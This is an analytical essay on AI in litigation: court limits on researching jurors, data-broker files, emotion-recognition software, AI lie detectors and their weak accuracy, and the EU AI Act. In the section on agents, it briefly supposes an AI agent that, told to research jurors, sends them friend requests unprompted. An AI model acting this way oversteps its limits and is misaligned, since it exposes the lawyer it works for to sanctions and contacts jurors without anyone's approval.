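Other courts have set different limits. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Use of the Internet and Social Media for Juror or Prospective Juror* requires lawyers to get permission before doing any online research on jurors and bars them from using what they can see only through their own social media accounts. A federal judge in New York let defence lawyers research jurors without restriction in *United States v. Milton* (2023), according to the New York Law Journal's *Social Media and the Law of Unintended Juror Contact* (2026).

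### When a party already has data on the jurors

A company that runs a search engine or social network may know a lot about jurors without doing any research. In January 2024, Google faced a patent trial in Massachusetts against Singular Computing, a small company. Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV barred both sides from researching prospective jurors during selection, even through public sources, because of privacy concerns and the companies' unequal resources. Once the jury was sworn in, each side could look up jurors' basic background in public sources, but Google's lawyers could use its search engine only as any member of the public could. Saylor also barred Google from using its non-public data on jurors. Google said it had never done so, according to Law360's *Google Can't Google Potential Jurors Before AI Patent Trial* (2024).

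Saylor's timing kept lawyers from using research to choose their strikes, but they could still read about the seated jurors before making their arguments, which is when the personal appeals that worried Alsup become useful.

The question returned in 2026, when Meta, Google and other companies faced trials over claims that their platforms had addicted young people. Early reports about the first trial, in Los Angeles, described rulings that Judge Carolyn Kuhl later changed. Yuan (2026) reported on 14 January, in *Meta, others face likely ban on using AI, other tools*, that the companies might be barred from using internal data, AI and facial recognition to research jurors. ABA Journal's *Jurors will remain anonymous in first social media addiction trial* described a tentative order under which the companies' lawyers would know the jurors' names but could not tell their clients.

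Kuhl ruled on 15 January that lawyers could research jurors only through public sources. The written terms approved a few days later were stricter, according to Daily Journal's *Snap exits first teen trial while key rulings steer social media litigation* (2026). They barred both sides from learning the jurors' names and from "any investigation or research" on any juror, including with facial recognition. The article does not mention AI in these final terms, but a ban on all research would cover an AI tool.

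The companies' lawyers had argued that they needed names and employment details to make their challenges, and had proposed limiting both sides to public sources. Without names, a lawyer could not have found the Facebook friendships in the Kentucky case. But anonymity solves the problem that stopped Alsup from imposing a ban, because spectators cannot look up jurors whose names they don't know. *Social Media Cases (JCCP5225)* (2026), a public notice from the Los Angeles Superior Court, also forbade anyone to photograph the jurors or use facial recognition on them.

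A federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, set a narrower limit in a Kentucky school district's case against the same kind of companies. *Meta, Others Can't Look At Internal Data To Probe Jury Pool* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 14 April 2026 she barred them from using non-public information, including their own internal data, to investigate prospective jurors. The companies did not oppose the request, and *Court considers recording Zuckerberg testimony for future MDL cases* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that each had promised not to use such data. The companies settled in May, before the trial began.

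### Agents, data files and inferences

Suppose a lawyer tells an AI agent to find out everything it can about 60 prospective jurors by morning, and the agent opens all their profiles on a social network through the firm's account. If the site notifies the jurors, the lawyer has done nothing wrong under Opinion 466. In New York, the lawyer has probably broken the rules if they knew about the notices, and in Orrick's court, not knowing would be no defense. If the agent also sends friend requests to see more, the lawyer is in trouble almost everywhere, even if nobody told it to do so. The lawyer is responsible for the agent, as Alston & Bird was for an investigator it had not hired directly. Turning on LinkedIn's private mode may not help, because the setting behaves differently across devices and account types, according to the New York Law Journal article.

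Buying a file on a juror from a data broker involves no contact with the juror, since the broker may have collected everything before the juror received a summons. Rule 3.5(b) does not apply, so the limits have to come from elsewhere. In the federal prosecution of Donald Trump, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order granting government motion for fair and protective jury procedures* (2023) allowed open-source research but barred non-public databases. Orrick's order allows a paid database only if its information comes from public sources. A juror's shopping history would probably fail both tests, but a lawyer may not be able to tell where each entry in a file came from. The file might also contain a copy of the juror's LinkedIn page. Orrick bans research on LinkedIn but allows databases of public information, and it is not obvious which rule covers a copy that can be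 viewed without notifying the juror.

Federal law also restricts access to credit reports. Faulkner (2025) writes in *When Jury Duty Means Surrendering Your Digital Life* that lawyers may not obtain them for jury selection, but that public records of bankruptcies, tax liens and court judgments reveal much of the same information.

Inferences are even harder to control, because a lawyer can draw them entirely from public posts. Software might guess a juror's religion from photographs of a festival, or depression from the wording of late-night posts. Few people in a jury pool are likely to have depression, so even a fairly accurate program could flag more healthy people than depressed ones. The people flagged won't know about the label, so they can't correct it. A lawyer could check by asking, but that might mean raising a juror's mental health in a courtroom.

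Rule 3.5(b) does not cover this research, because the lawyer communicates with nobody. Rule 4.4(a) forbids lawyers to do things that have no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden someone, but choosing a jury is a substantial purpose. Faulkner concludes that "anything goes so long as jurors never find out". That is nearly true of the contact rule, but it overstates lawyers' freedom overall, because judges can restrict their sources and discrimination law limits how they may use some inferences. In California, for example, those limits cover inferences about religion. The federal ban on discriminatory strikes does not cover health.

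Rules on how lawyers use information would cover inferences about jurors better than rules on contact. Faulkner proposes that courts treat data on jurors like the confidential documents that parties exchange before trial, with limits on how lawyers use it and rules for disposing of it afterwards. Alsup's record of searches would also help if it included what a program had concluded about each juror. A judge could then see, for example, that a lawyer had a list of jurors labelled as depressed. Neither measure would stop a lawyer from drawing conclusions from a church in a juror's photograph. A ban on all research would, but it would also protect jurors who lie about knowing the victim's family.

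## Reading emotions from faces and voices

Lawyers who may not contact jurors can still watch them. They have long looked for nods, crossed arms and frowns, and companies now sell software meant to do the same on video. The technique, called affect recognition, infers emotion from a person's face, voice, posture or words.

If a program reports that a juror disliked the plaintiff's request for damages, the report is right only if three things are true. The program must have detected a real movement, such as the eyebrows drawing together in a frown. The frown must have expressed an emotion such as annoyance, not concentration or a headache. And the annoyance must have been about the money, in a way that will affect the juror's vote.

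### From a movement to a label

Researchers describe facial movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It gives each visible movement a number, regardless of what the person feels. Lowering the brows, for example, is number 4. Coders need weeks of training to apply the system, and developers train software on faces that these coders have labeled.

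*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of the evidence on facial expressions, reports that such software agrees with expert coders more than 90 percent of the time on posed, well-lit faces seen from the front. In a 2017 contest where 38 programs coded everyday images, accuracy fell below 83 percent. A juror in the back row, half turned towards a witness, is more like the everyday images. Programs have probably improved since then, but *More than just smiling* (Manokara, Teulings and colleagues, 2026) still cautions that the software misses tiny movements and can mistake shadows for muscle activity.

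Naming an emotion requires a different kind of training. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, trained one of their programs on 247,292 YouTube clips of faces, which English speakers in India had labelled with the expressions they saw. Nobody asked the people in the clips what they felt, so the program learned to predict which expressions viewers would see in a face. Voice and text programs usually learn in a similar way, from recordings or sentences that people have labelled.

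Other training and test material consists of posed expressions. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, criticise their field for relying on posed faces. For instance, Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi (2026), in *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, tested a commercial program on volunteers who made positive, negative and neutral expressions for the study. A program can pass that test and still misread a juror who is trying to look impassive.

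### Who uses it, and on whom

The best-documented use is on mock jurors. EmotionTrac, which began in advertising, tracks about 100 points on each panelist's face as they watch a lawyer's presentation. Its chief executive, Aaron Itzkowitz, said in 2022 that about 50 lawyers were using it, according to Biometric Update's *Emotion recognition AI finding fans among lawyers swaying juries and potential clients*. The Jury Lab advertises a similar service for up to twelve mock jurors at a time, built on Affectiva's software.

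Accounts describe the use of software to watch real jurors as a prospect, not an established practice. Itzkowitz said that judges were not ready to allow the cameras. U.S. Legal Support's *How Jury Consultants Analyze Nonverbal Cues* promotes AI analysis of faces and postures for jury selection and calls its predictive power "increasingly accurate". In Attorney at Law Magazine's *Serious Issues Posed by Emotion Analytics in the Courtroom*, two lawyers from Robins Kaplan point out that mock jurors can consent to the analysis, while real jurors might never know that someone had analyzed a courtroom video or phone recording. They also fear that lawyers who learned of a juror's reaction would use it to seek a mistrial, or that somebody would try to intimidate the juror.

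Lexitas already sells software that analyses depositions. It claims to extract up to 30,000 features from a witness's video, audio and words, including eye movements, breathing, pauses and tremors. The program gives each answer a positive and a negative score from 0 to 100, and compares the witness only with their own behaviour that day. LawNext, a legal technology news site, described the feature at its launch as a way to assess credibility. Lexitas says it does not label anyone truthful or deceitful, and doing so would require separate evidence.

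Speech Craft Analytics planned a voice tool for depositions. Its program estimates how a speaker should sound given their sex, origin and setting, then flags passages that are faster, louder or shakier than expected. The company's founder, David Pope, told Legal Dive before the launch that he didn't know of anyone using such technology in law. The first customers were investors, who used it to look for nervousness in company executives' calls.

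### What Barrett and colleagues tested

Studies usually measure how often angry people scowl, but a lawyer who infers anger from a scowl needs to know how often scowling people are angry. The two figures can be very different because people also scowl for other reasons.

Barrett and colleagues therefore applied three tests. A facial expression is *reliable* if people usually make it when they feel the emotion. It is *specific* if they seldom make it when they don't feel the emotion. It is *generalisable* if both results hold across situations and populations. On the scale they adapted from earlier researchers, a rate of 70 to 90 percent is strong evidence, 40 to 69 percent is moderate, and 20 to 39 percent is weak.

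Their figures for reliability come from a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22 percent of emotional events, with averages for particular emotions ranging from 11 to 35 percent. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These results are better than chance, but people usually showed the emotion in some other way or not at all.

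Barrett and colleagues could not calculate an overall figure for specificity because most studies had not reported how often people made the face without the emotion. The examples they found were discouraging. A smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes is supposed to show real happiness, but people can produce it on purpose. Whether judo fighters smiled this way just after winning a match depended more on whether they were interacting with an audience than on how happy they said they were. A juror may likewise smile at a lawyer just to be polite.

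The evidence for generalisability was also thin. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured the spontaneous expressions of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. Their fourth criterion, validity, requires independent proof that the person felt the emotion, which no bodily measure supplies. Across hundreds of experiments, anger had no consistent physical signature, and sweating could go up, go down or stay the same. This is a problem for deposition software that treats breathing or tremor as a sign of a particular state. The review's figures are for faces, though, and do not measure how well voices reveal emotion.

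### The reply from defenders of basic emotions

Ekman and other supporters of the basic-emotion theory hold that emotions such as anger and fear each have a typical, evolved expression that people everywhere share. They argue that low reliability does not refute this, because people hide, soften or exaggerate their feelings to suit the occasion. Newer defenders add that researchers have looked for too few emotions and too few stock expressions.

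Cowen and colleagues provide the best data for this side. Several of them worked for Hume AI, which sells emotion-measuring software, and another, Dacher Keltner, is a prominent defender of the theory. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, along with reports of what the videos made them feel. Facial expressions averaged over many viewers were good predictors of the average reported feeling, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. When only one viewer's face was used, the correlation dropped to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan.

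By the study's formula for adding viewers, twelve American faces would give a correlation of roughly 0.57. Facial coding of a whole mock jury might therefore show which part of an opening statement amuses or disgusts people. But the researchers had asked participants to react expressively to videos chosen for their emotional effect, and mock jurors listening to an accountant testify would probably show less emotion. Lawyers can also ask mock jurors how they felt, so the software is useful mainly for timing reactions or catching those that people don't mention.

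Research from 2026 supports both sides in part. Manokara and colleagues filmed 163 Dutch speakers as they recalled experiences of 22 positive emotions. Nine of the emotions had distinct facial patterns, eight shared a pattern with one other emotion, and five had no pattern. Yet Nikolic, Kret and colleagues (2026), in *How and Why Emotions are Expressed*, conclude that expressions are not a direct readout of an inner state, because people regulate them. One of these researchers, Disa Sauter, also worked on the studies by Cowen and Manokara. Lee, Hwang and Kim (2026), in *From seeing to showing*, note that people who deliberately suppress an expression still feel almost the same emotion. Jurors have good reason to suppress their expressions, because judges expect them to keep an open mind.

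The two sides still disagree about why faces vary, but this matters little to a lawyer studying one juror, because an annoyed juror who keeps a straight face is unreadable whichever side is right. Cowen and colleagues themselves write that their results do not support treating facial movements as diagnostic of underlying emotions.

### Culture, race and disability

Cowen and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on American faces could predict what Japanese viewers felt. Its predictions had almost no correlation with the viewers' feelings (0.01). When the researchers adjusted for how strongly people in each country moved their faces, the correlation rose to 0.67. The expressions seem to have had similar meanings in both countries, but Japanese participants showed them less intensely.

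Lexitas makes a similar adjustment by comparing witnesses only with themselves, and says that this makes cultural differences irrelevant. The comparison should help with a witness who is always reserved or always animated, but it does not explain why a witness's behavior changes. Someone who tenses up at the mention of a red car may be hiding something, or may have lost a relative in one.

The evidence on race is less direct. *Gender Shades*, the best-known study of racial gaps in commercial face analysis, tested whether programs could tell men from women, not whether they could recognise emotions. *Ethics and bias in emotional AI* argues that the gaps carry over because emotion programs depend on the same kind of face analysis, which is plausible but still needs testing. People's own errors are another possible source of bias. In *The Development of Emotion Recognition Skills from Childhood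 to Adolescence*, children and teenagers recognised anger on 93 percent of white faces but only 68 percent of Asian ones. If the adults who label training data make similar mistakes, software will learn them. Itzkowitz claims that EmotionTrac cannot be biased because it looks only at points common to all human faces, but he overlooks that people decided what the movements of those points mean.

Disability can keep a person's face from showing what they feel. People with Möbius syndrome feel emotions but cannot move their faces to express them, as Lee and colleagues explain. Parkinson's disease makes spontaneous expressions weaker and shorter, according to *Motor symptoms of Parkinson's disease*, and patients often struggle to make a face that matches their mood. *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals* describes an earlier test in which facial emotion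 programs had limited accuracy on autistic children. Software could wrongly mark any of these people as cold or bored.

### Language models that look at faces

Multimodal language models, which accept images, video and sound as well as text, may replace some of this specialised software. A lawyer could upload a clip and ask how the witness feels. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which models chose from eight labels for a face that the answer key called sad. One model answered "surprise". Another answered "neutral" and explained that the eyebrows were relaxed and the mouth showed no distinct curve. A fluent explanation like this could easily persuade a lawyer who had not looked closely at the picture.

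Specialised models also have trouble. *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse* (2026) presents a model trained on twelve combined datasets and acknowledges that the model may struggle with sarcasm and with emotions that reverse. Both are common in cross-examination.

Language models may also judge character from a face. Across the seven experiments in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o picked the face that human prejudice would favour about 75 percent of the time. When judging competence, it did so 88 percent of the time, compared with about 63 percent for people. It also inferred criminality from irrelevant features. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may label expressions better, but a face often does not show what the person feels.

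### A juror who frowns when a lawyer mentions damages

Suppose a plaintiff's lawyer mentions damages to 40 prospective jurors and annoys eight of them. Barrett has said that people scowl (lower their brows) about 25 percent of the time when they are angry, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. If annoyance works the same way, about two of the eight will scowl and the other six will not, which makes scowling an unreliable sign of annoyance.

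A lawyer can infer more from a frown if its specificity is high, meaning that few of the 32 other jurors frown because they are concentrating, squinting or worried about something unrelated to the case. Nobody knows how many do, so the table uses three values.

| Other jurors who frown | Total frowning, on average | Share of frowning jurors who are annoyed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2.6 | 76 percent |
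| 10 percent | 5.2 | 38 percent |
| 25 percent | 10.0 | 20 percent |

In the last row, a frown is no evidence of annoyance, because 20 percent of frowning jurors are annoyed, the same share as in the whole group. In the middle row, a frown is a real clue, but only 38 percent of frowning jurors are annoyed. If the software misses a fifth of frowns and wrongly reports one on 5 percent of other faces, 32 percent of the jurors it reports as frowning are annoyed.

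The 25 percent figure also may not hold for every juror. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* reports that people in more individualist cultures furrow their brows more often. A juror from a less individualist culture might be just as annoyed without furrowing their brow.

Even a juror who is annoyed may be annoyed with the defendant, perhaps because the lawyer has just described what the defendant did. If half the annoyed jurors are angry with the defendant, only about 16 percent of those the software flags are annoyed by the claim, compared with 10 percent of the whole group. A lawyer who struck a juror for frowning would usually remove someone who had no objection to the claim, and sometimes an ally. *Jurors' Body Language*, from the trial consultants at Trial Exhibits, Inc., treats non-verbal behaviour as a clue to how someone feels at a given moment,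 not to their basic attitudes. The lawyer would learn more by asking the juror what they think about damages.

A strike based on a frown may not survive a challenge either. Washington's General Rule 37 invalidates a strike based on a juror's body language or demeanour unless the judge or the opposing lawyer corroborates the behaviour. An expression that only software detected would fail that requirement.

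### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act specifically regulates emotion recognition systems, which it defines as AI that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The definition excludes software that analyses a written transcript or only detects a frown. The Act's preamble lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings of emotion recognition, the same three that Barrett and colleagues had named.

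Since February 2025 the Act has banned using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Pope suggested to Legal Dive that companies could use his voice tool to check a whistleblower's claim. An EU employer that analysed an employee's voice for nervousness would probably break the ban. A law firm that scored its own trainees' nerves in rehearsal might break it too.

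The ban would not normally cover a lawyer who used the software on a juror or an opposing witness. A courtroom is a workplace for the judge and the clerk, but jurors are not there as employees, and the lawyer is not their employer or teacher. The preamble justifies the ban by the imbalance of power at work and in education. Jurors cannot walk out either, which is a good argument for protecting them too, but the text does not cover them.

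The Act treats emotion recognition outside the banned settings as high-risk. Sellers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, document how the system works and state its accuracy. Lawyers who use such a system will have to follow its instructions, have a competent person oversee it and keep its logs. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). A separate provision requires users to tell people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them, which would rule out using one secretly on jurors.

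These rules will rarely affect an American trial, because they apply mainly to companies that sell or use the systems in the EU, or whose systems' results are used there. They could still help American buyers if a seller published the same documentation everywhere. The value of an accuracy figure would depend on what the seller measured. A seller could meet a requirement to state accuracy by reporting that its program matches onlookers' labels 90 percent of the time, without anyone having checked what the people on screen felt.

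## Detecting lies in testimony

A witness can be nervous and truthful, so software that rates honesty has to detect whether people believe what they are saying, not just whether they are stressed. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) defines deception by the speaker's belief, not by the facts. A witness who wrongly remembers a green light is making an error, while one who saw nothing and claims the light was green is lying, even if it was green.

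American perjury law also depends on belief. Witnesses commit perjury by swearing to something important that they do not believe, but a true answer that misleads is not perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but did not mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, reasoning that the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question.

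### A lie score and a contradiction check

TruthOrLie, a product covered by Bloomberg Government, scores how likely it is that a speaker is lying. Its founder, Michael Breyer, gave an algorithm videos of people known to have lied and had it look for similarities in their speech, faces and body language. The program then searches for the same features in a deposition. In the company's demonstration, it shows four red bars and the word "lie" for a 2007 interview in which the baseball player Alex Rodriguez denied using performance-enhancing drugs. He later admitted using steroids.

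Wexler, a London company, sells software that flags anything a witness says that conflicts with the case documents lawyers have uploaded. The company's founder, Gregory Mostyn, calls this fact-checking and says it is not up to the company to decide whether something is a lie.

Suppose a company director testifies that she barely knows a board member. TruthOrLie might score her as deceptive because of her tone, while Wexler might find an email in which she thanks him for a family holiday. The lawyer can show her the email and ask for an explanation, which could be innocent. She can't explain a score in the same way, because neither she nor the lawyer knows what in her face or voice produced it.

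A contradiction check misses any lie that the documents do not contradict, and it flags honest mistakes as readily as lies. It can also flag accurate testimony when the document is wrong. It would not have flagged the film producer's answer, which was true.

Breyer told Bloomberg Government that internal testing put TruthOrLie's accuracy "constantly over 70%". A buyer would need separate figures for how often it catches lies and how often it correctly identifies honest people. If the demonstration video features only famous liars, it cannot show the second figure, because a program that called everybody a liar would get every case right.

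### What people can detect unaided

Breyer compares his figure with people's own ability to detect lies, which is poor. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined the results of 206 reports with more than 24,000 judges and found that people correctly sorted truths from lies 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Experience does not seem to help much, even for police officers.

Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, had 246 people each judge whether eight short accounts of a bad experience were true, when half were invented. Participants correctly judged 59 percent of the true accounts but only 38 percent of the false ones, so overall they did no better than chance. They watched a video, listened to a recording or read a transcript, and the format made no significant difference.

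Most supposed signs of lying do not indicate deception. DePaulo and colleagues (2003) examined 158 cues across 120 studies and found that nearly three quarters had no relation to deception and most of the rest were weakly related. People commonly believe that liars avoid eye contact, fidget and look nervous, and a lawyer who relies on these beliefs will tend to suspect anxious witnesses.

What people say is a better clue to lying than how they look. Bogaard and colleagues explain that liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more, and that trained assessors who score such features sometimes reach about 70 percent accuracy. Participants in their own experiment correctly identified only two of ten useful verbal cues, incoherence and inconsistency. Software could do better than people by applying many weak cues consistently, so people's performance does not rule out a program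 that is right 70 percent of the time. It is unclear, however, whether the tests behind such figures measure lying.

### The 121 courtroom clips

Many of the most impressive results come from a single collection of courtroom videos, which researchers at the University of Michigan published in 2015. It contains 121 short clips of 56 people, 61 labelled deceptive and 60 truthful. The researchers could not know what each speaker believed, so they based the labels largely on trial outcomes. Early programs classified 60 to 75 percent of the clips correctly, and newer ones have done much better.

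When a dataset has about two clips per person, a program can score well by recognising people instead of detecting lies. Suppose 60 percent of the test clips show someone who also appears in the training clips, and 90 percent of those test clips have the same label as that person's training clips. A program that matches faces and guesses on the rest would be right 74 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5). Researchers can prevent this by putting all of a person's clips in either the training set or the test set.

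It is harder to stop a program from learning the setting. If most of the liars come from televised murder trials and most of the truth-tellers from interviews, the program may learn the difference in lighting, sound or camera angle. Several programs scored 100 percent on a collection of real and fake book reviews for a similar reason. The real and fake reviews covered different books, so words such as "thriller" appeared only in the fakes, as Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb (2026) explain in *Semantics of Subterfuge*.

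*LegalEye* (2025) describes a program that reached 97 percent accuracy on English-language testimony, 85 percent on Spanish and 86 percent on Tagalog. The researchers built the English collection by merging the Michigan clips by speaker and adding 199 of their own. The collection has one clip for each of 255 people, so the program could not have reached 97 percent by recognising repeated speakers.

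The labels are a bigger problem. The researchers assumed that each verdict was correct and compared the speaker's statement with it. If a speaker who had been found guilty was talking about something unrelated to the accusation, they labelled the clip deceptive, on the theory that a guilty person making ordinary conversation is hiding an emotion. A program that matches these labels may be predicting convictions rather than detecting lies.

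Verdicts are also sometimes wrong. *LegalEye* cites research suggesting that about 6 percent of convictions leading to prison are mistaken. If 6 percent of the clips labelled deceptive showed innocent people telling the truth, a perfect lie detector would match 94 percent of those labels and, at best, all of the truthful ones, averaging 97 percent. The part of the program that analysed only faces averaged 98.6 percent on the same measure. The difference is small enough to be luck, but any other wrong labels, such as for a guilty defendant who told the truth in the chosen clip, would widen it.

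Analysis of the words alone reached only 63 to 65 percent. Psychologists would expect the opposite, since words are usually a better guide to lying than faces. Perhaps the videos of convicted and cleared people differed in some other way. The people who found and cropped the clips knew which were supposed to be deceptive. Somebody also had to decide which 25 seconds of a long testimony to use, although *LegalEye* argues that cropping involves no judgement.

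### When the material changes

A cross-domain test, in which researchers train a program on one kind of material and test it on another, gives a better idea of how it would do on a lawyer's own witnesses. *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program built from a language model that can process video and sound. The program lists cues in the face and voice, explains its reasoning and classifies the speaker as lying or truthful. It was 88 percent accurate on the Michigan clips. The table shows its accuracy on those clips and on three other collections.

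| Material | Trained on the same kind | Trained on other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Courtroom clips | 88 percent | not tested |
| Game show, invented stories | 73 percent | 63 percent |
| Laboratory, false descriptions of pictures | 63 percent | 60 percent |
| Laboratory, false opinions about people | 61 percent | 57 percent |

The average in the last column is about 60 percent. It can't be compared directly with the 88 percent figure, because the cross-domain tests did not include the courtroom clips. On the collections with both figures, accuracy fell by four to ten points when the material changed. The courtroom result is so far above the others that it needs an explanation.

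Lies in court may be easier to spot. A defendant facing prison has more to lose than a game show contestant, and some researchers think high stakes make the signs of lying stronger. Or the program may have learned to recognize the speakers, the setting or the verdicts instead of lies. Testing it on depositions of new people, with documents proving which answers were lies, would help show which explanation is right.

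A deposition in a contract dispute differs from all four collections, so 60 percent seems a better guess than 88 for how the program would do there. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, tested a range of methods across public collections and got a similar best average, 59.7 percent.

Huang and colleagues also collected 1,695 clips from versions of *To Tell the Truth*, a television show in which three contestants claim the same profession and two of them are impostors. They tested their program on clips from the U.S., Germany, Vietnam and Bulgaria. When they trained and tested it on clips from the same country, its accuracy averaged 62.6 percent, lower than the 66.7 percent it would have scored by calling every contestant an impostor.

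A lawyer can check the written explanations against the video, for example to see whether the witness really looked away, which a bare score does not allow. However, the model learned to write these explanations from examples that GPT-4o drafted and people corrected, and some of them describe cues that are not in the video. Even when a witness did look away, that is weak evidence of a lie.

### Lie detection from transcripts

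Lawyers have far more transcripts than video, and language models can read them cheaply. Samaradiwakara and colleagues tested 13 models on the words alone from the Michigan clips, Italian court hearings and five non-legal collections. GPT-4o did best on the Michigan transcripts, scoring 84.6 out of 100 on a version of F1, a measure that rewards finding lies and avoiding false alarms.

That test used only about a dozen transcripts, so a single answer could change the score by several points. In ten repeats of the test on different parts of the collection, GPT-4o averaged 78.1. Another model's score fell from 78 to 61 and a third's rose from 48 to 63, which suggests that luck strongly affected the first results.

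GPT-4o also needed help to score 78.1. For each transcript it judged, it received the four most similar labelled ones, two truthful and two deceptive. Without these examples, it scored 53.6. The examples may have taught it what lying in court sounds like. But in a collection with two clips per person, the most similar transcript may come from the same person in the same trial, in which case its label would give away the answer. All the models in the comparison are fairly old, and newer ones might do better, but they would face the same problem with the labels.

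Velutharambath and colleagues suspected that lie-detection programs generally succeed by learning quirks of a dataset, so they built datasets that separate what a writer believes from what is true. Volunteers wrote arguments in favour of a statement and reported whether they believed it. Someone could therefore argue dishonestly for something true. The usual verbal cues had almost no relation to dishonesty, and programs that had done well on other datasets performed close to chance. Language models tended to treat factually correct arguments as honest.

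These were written arguments by people with little at stake, so they do not prove that testimony contains no signs of lying. But they suggest that in court, a model using plausibility as a guide to honesty may mistake an honest witness with an unlikely story for a liar and miss a rehearsed lie that fits the known facts.

*The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports twelve studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people in recordings were lying. Its biases changed with the setting. When people talked about their friends, it mostly believed them, and it reached its best accuracy, 57.7 percent. When interviewers questioned people about cheating, it judged more than three quarters of them to be lying. On one set of interviews, human judges had been right over 70 percent of the time, but the model's accuracy fell to 15.9 percent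 once the mix of honest and dishonest people was realistic.

Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about the best current ones. But Markowitz and Levine ran it through Viewpoints, which sells simulated juries to lawyers. A simulated juror that distrusts anyone under questioning could make a witness seem much less credible than real jurors would find them.

### What a flag is worth

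A realistic mix of lies and truths matters because most answers in a deposition are probably true. Suppose a witness gives 100 answers, 20 of which are lies, and a tool correctly classifies 70 percent of the lies and 70 percent of the truths. It flags 14 of the 20 lies and 24 of the 80 true answers, so only 14 of its 38 flags (37 percent) are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy and for a more honest witness, who tells five lies in 100 answers.

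| Accuracy on both lies and truths | Flags, with 20 lies | Share of flags that are right, with 20 lies | Share of flags that are right, with 5 lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 44 | 27 percent | 7 percent |
| 70 percent | 38 | 37 percent | 11 percent |
| 88 percent | 27 | 65 percent | 28 percent |
| 97 percent | 22 | 89 percent | 63 percent |

At 60 percent accuracy, close to the result in the cross-domain tests, nearly three in four flagged answers are true. Even with *LegalEye*'s 97 percent accuracy, more than a third of the answers a tool flagged from the honest witness would be true. Nobody knows how often witnesses lie in depositions, so a lawyer can't tell which column applies.

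A tool that is 70 percent accurate is still somewhat informative. A randomly chosen answer would be a lie 20 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for a flagged answer. Breyer presents the tool as a way to find answers worth pursuing, and for that purpose a wrong flag wastes only a few minutes of questioning. A wrong flag does more harm if it leads the lawyer to turn down a fair settlement, drop an honest witness or decide that a client is lying.

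Several flags on one witness may also be little stronger evidence of lying than a single flag. The calculation treats each answer separately, but an unusual accent or speech habit could trigger the tool on every answer. A lawyer might then mistake ten flags for ten independent pieces of evidence.

### Leaving the decision to a person

Breyer and Mostyn both say that human involvement reduces the ethical problems of their products. That is plausible for a contradiction check, because a person can read the document, but a person has no similar way to check a lie score.

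Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested how people use AI lie detectors. They showed 373 people statements about events such as car accidents and operations, along with the judgments of an invented AI. The AI was 89 percent accurate for some participants and 54 percent accurate for others. People followed the more accurate AI more often, but the more confident the AI was, the more they departed from its judgment, especially when it called a statement a lie. Their involvement either made the results worse or made no difference.

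Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people's overconfidence in their ability to spot lies and to the social consequences of accusing someone. A lawyer questioning the other side's witness faces no such consequences, and may well err in the opposite direction. They also describe an earlier experiment by von Schenk and colleagues that is closer to a lawyer's situation. People who chose to see an algorithm's predictions, as lawyers who buy a lie detector do, were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw them automatically.

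Human judgement is better used in questioning that brings out checkable facts. For example, an interviewer can hold back a document until the witness has committed to an account. Good cross-examiners already do this, and a contradiction check can help them find the right document in time.

### Why courts usually keep lie detector results out

American courts have excluded lie detector results for about a century. Most of these cases involve the polygraph, which records reactions such as breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions. Some states allow the results if both sides agree in advance, and New Mexico is unusual in admitting them more generally.

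The leading Supreme Court case on polygraph evidence is *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). Edward Scheffer, an airman who had been helping Air Force investigators with drug cases, tested positive for methamphetamine. A polygraph examiner found no sign of deception when he denied using drugs. Scheffer wanted to use this result at his court-martial, but a military rule banned all polygraph evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the ban because experts did not agree that the polygraph was reliable.

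Four justices also argued that deciding whom to believe is the jury's job and that jurors might defer too readily to a machine. Four others upheld the ban without accepting this argument, and doubted that a total ban was wise. One of them was Stephen Breyer, whose son founded TruthOrLie. A much more accurate lie detector would weaken the main reason for the ban, though some judges would still object to the detector.

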